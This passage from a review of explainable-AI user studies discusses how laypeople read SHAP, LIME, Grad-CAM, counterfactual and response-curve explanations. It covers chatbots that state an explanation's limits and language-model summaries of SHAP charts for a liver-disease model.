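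One version of the screen added context with an introduction to the model and the cards, a note from an insurance expert on why each feature can affect prices, and a card stating that the model doesn't use gender. Another let people explore by re-sorting the cards or looking up the price Marianne would have got with, for example, a different car. A third had both additions, and a fourth had neither.

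The 80 participants were aged 18 to 35 and reported little knowledge of AI or insurance. They could see the screen while they marked each of 22 statements as true, false or "I don't know".

| Version | Correct answers (out of 22) | Satisfaction (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

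Context and exploration both clearly raised satisfaction, but neither clearly raised understanding. Context came close, with an average gain of 1.15 correct answers. Part of that gain may come from questions that the added text answered directly, such as whether a particular feature affects the price.

The quiz gave people little chance to show what they had learned from exploring alternative prices. Looking up the price for another car shows what would happen if something changed, which an attribution doesn't. But the quiz statements were about which features affected Marianne's price, whether they had raised or lowered it, and whether they would affect someone else's price differently. Bove and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues had the opposite result, with an interactive display improving understanding but not satisfaction. Bove and colleagues suspect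 that people expect so little openness from insurers that almost any explanation satisfies them.

### Asking an expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask about anything they hadn't understood. They recruited 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. None had been involved in research on explainable AI, but 16 came from engineering (including computer science) and 26 from the sciences (including mathematics).

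Participants saw five photographs. Three image classifiers gave the same answer for each photograph, and a LIME or Grad-CAM explanation came with each answer. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photographs. Half then discussed an explanation in a text chat for about 15 minutes on average. They believed they were talking to an AI, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the same page without the chat. Everyone then repeated the task and rated their own understanding again.

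| Explanation and activity | Right choices before | Right choices after | Felt understanding before (out of 7) | Felt understanding after (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.03 | 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The conversations clearly helped, while reading alone did not. But even after discussing LIME, people chose the right classifier only just over half the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. They still felt they understood LIME almost as well as others felt they understood Grad-CAM.

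Zhang and colleagues also chose photographs for which the best classifier had the most sensible-looking explanation, one that marked several distinctive parts of an animal and little of the background. An expert could therefore have improved people's choices by mentioning what a good classifier relies on, without teaching them what a LIME weight is. The readers' page described the classifier, the explanation method and one example explanation, but it couldn't address a particular person's confusion. A page that answered common questions might have helped readers more.

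Of the 397 questions people asked, only 16 were about how to read the picture, while 186 were about what explanation methods are and how they work. Several people took "heat map" literally and wondered how a photograph could show an animal's temperature. Others confused the explanation method with the classifier, and one asked whether the method was "what the model uses to classify".

Another participant had worked out that LIME and the classifier were separate, and asked how anyone could be sure that they follow the same logic, which is the right question to ask about a surrogate. A quiz about the lengths and colours of the bars wouldn't distinguish people who had thought of this question from those who believed that LIME was part of the classifier.

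### Leaky explanations

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi looked more closely at how such misunderstandings arise. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. A neural network had used six facts about an applicant called Alex to score him 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 to get a higher credit limit.

The interviewees looked at three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of response curves, which show how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. The researchers asked which features had the biggest impact, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

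The interviewees mostly read the ranking and the signs in the SHAP chart correctly. But four of the nine took a feature's sign as advice on whether to raise or lower its value. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. The chart doesn't support this, because a higher value could lower the score further.

The other two explanations led to different mistakes. Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. All nine judged importance from the shape of the response curves and assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

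The researchers call these explanations "leaky", after a term from software development. Programmers use tools that hide complicated details, and a tool leaks when its user needs to know one of those details. An explanation leaks when the answer to a reader's question depends on how a program constructed the explanation, which the chart doesn't show. Readers then assume an answer, often without noticing.

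The same explanation can therefore be sound for one question and leaky for another. A SHAP chart can show Alex which features contributed most to his score, but it is leaky if he wants to know what to change. The researchers didn't test minimal regions, but the idea applies to them too. If a reader learns that the ear is enough for the model to answer "cat", they still can't infer what it would answer without the ear.

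Giving people more information didn't reliably help. The interviewees next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained enough information to answer every question. They tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One person had inferred a ranking from the response curves, thought the SHAP chart matched it, and took this as proof that the curves show importance.

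A simple chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either. It gave the right information but didn't say why the first explanation couldn't provide it. One interviewee read about SHAP values and still treated the features in the counterfactual explanation as the most important.

### What happens when a chatbot states the limits

The researchers then built a better chatbot, which compares each question with a written description of what the explanation on the screen can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user so and gives the reason. For example, a SHAP chart compares an applicant's current details with those of an average applicant, so it can't predict what would happen if the details changed. The full version then adds a second explanation that answers the question, such as a response curve.

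The test involved 316 people from Prolific, 71 per cent of whom said they had less than moderate knowledge of AI. About half saw SHAP charts and the rest saw response curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group could also use a chatbot that only stated the limits, and a third could use the full version of the chatbot.

After working through two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", much like the "cannot infer" option in the group's earlier study of 200 people.

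| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated, second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, supported questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unsupported questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP, overall | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Response curves, unsupported questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Response curves, overall | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Two of the overall figures for SHAP don't match the rows above them. With four supported and six unsupported questions, they should be 44.3 per cent for the explanation alone and 71.6 per cent for the full chatbot. The improvement is about 27 percentage points with either set of figures.

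Stating the limits helped a lot with the unsupported questions, and the second explanation helped further. Scores on the supported questions also rose, so people hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. But even with the full chatbot, people got about a third of the unsupported questions about SHAP wrong.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people without a chatbot. The instructions for the chatbot groups told them to find out what the explanation can and can't show, and suggested questions very close to those in the test, such as whether a better payment record would raise the applicant's score. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only the explanation. A printed list of limits with some practice questions might have had part of the same effect, but nobody received one. No group got the second explanation without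 a statement of the limits either, so the evidence that the second explanation alone wouldn't be enough comes from the nine interviews.

People's ratings hardly reflected these differences. All the groups found the explanations about equally easy to understand, including those who got most of the unsupported questions wrong. People who had learned about the SHAP chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people who saw it without a chatbot did. Adding the second explanation reversed this difference. A company that measured only customer satisfaction might therefore remove a warning that had helped its customers.

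The trial didn't include LIME, integrated gradients or minimal regions. The same approach could work for them. The main warning about a sufficient region is that the model might give the same answer without it, but the limits of LIME and integrated gradients would take longer to explain.

### Which explanations belong together?

In an earlier paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, the same group (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues that listing everything an explanation leaves out is impractical because the list would overwhelm people. They suggest pairing the explanation with another that addresses the mistakes readers are most likely to make.

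In one example, a chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack. That person may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change it. On its own, the counterfactual explanation could make blood pressure and exercise look like the most important features, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributed more.

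To compare possible pairs, they define what a reader gains when explanation *Y* joins explanation *X*:

gain = information in *Y* − information that *X* and *Y* share

The two explanations should share little, so that the reader learns something new, but enough that the reader can connect them. A counterfactual explanation shares too little with a ranking of features for the whole model and too much with a set of decision rules, since both the counterfactual and the rules describe which feature values lead to which outcome. The formula is hard to apply exactly because it requires a number for how much understandable information an explanation contains. Xuan and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the explanation's length or the number of new concepts in it.

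They left user studies for later, and the nine interviews don't support the idea that a good pair of explanations is enough on its own. The screen with all three explanations included feature weights and a counterfactual explanation, the same pair as in the heart-attack example, and people still misread them. The larger trial supports the more limited claim that a second explanation helps once people know why the first one can't answer their question.

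For the cat photograph, a display could show both the ear, which is enough for the model to answer "cat", and the ear and whiskers together, which form the smallest region whose removal changes that answer. A reader could then see that the ear is enough but not needed. None of these studies tested such a pair.

### Summaries by a language model

A language model can also turn a chart into ordinary prose. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, wrote a program that sends ChatGPT SHAP charts and values, along with descriptions of the features and the predictive model's purpose, and asks for an explanation suited to the reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease, mainly from blood tests.

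Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions on a scale from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average rating was 1.55 for the charts alone, 2.64 for the charts with a summary that ChatGPT wrote without background information, and 3.28 for the charts with the full summary. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2.

The ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The laypeople's agreement with a statement about feeling confident that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8. Nobody had to answer a question about the explanation, so these seven people could have felt much better informed without reading it any more accurately. That is a real possibility, given how confident Zhang and colleagues' participants felt about LIME.

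Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT itself sometimes misread the charts, confusing the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so they added definitions of the symbols to its instructions. A newer language model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Another problem is harder to notice. In a sample summary, a liver enzyme called ALT has a SHAP value of −0.03, meaning it slightly lowered the patient's predicted risk. According to the summary, this indicates that the patient's ALT level might be in a safer range. That may well be true, but the SHAP value doesn't show it, because a model can also lower its prediction in response to an unhealthy level. The interviewee who assumed that Alex's negative features must have low values made a similar inference, but here the conclusion is already in the text given to the reader.

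The summary also mentions alcohol as a possible reason for another high value. A lay reader can't tell that this comes from general medical knowledge rather than from the model or the chart. A fluent summary can therefore hide the same gap as a chart, and may do so more effectively, because it already includes the doubtful inference that a chart leaves to the reader.

The chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* also used a language model to write its replies, but its designers had listed the conclusions that each explanation doesn't support, and separate programs calculated the values and drew the charts. It still chose an unsuitable tool for 17 of 100 questions that the researchers checked. Dwiyanti and colleagues describe narrower safeguards, which define the symbols and remind readers that a prediction isn't a diagnosis, but don't warn them that a negative SHAP value isn't the same as a healthy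 blood test.
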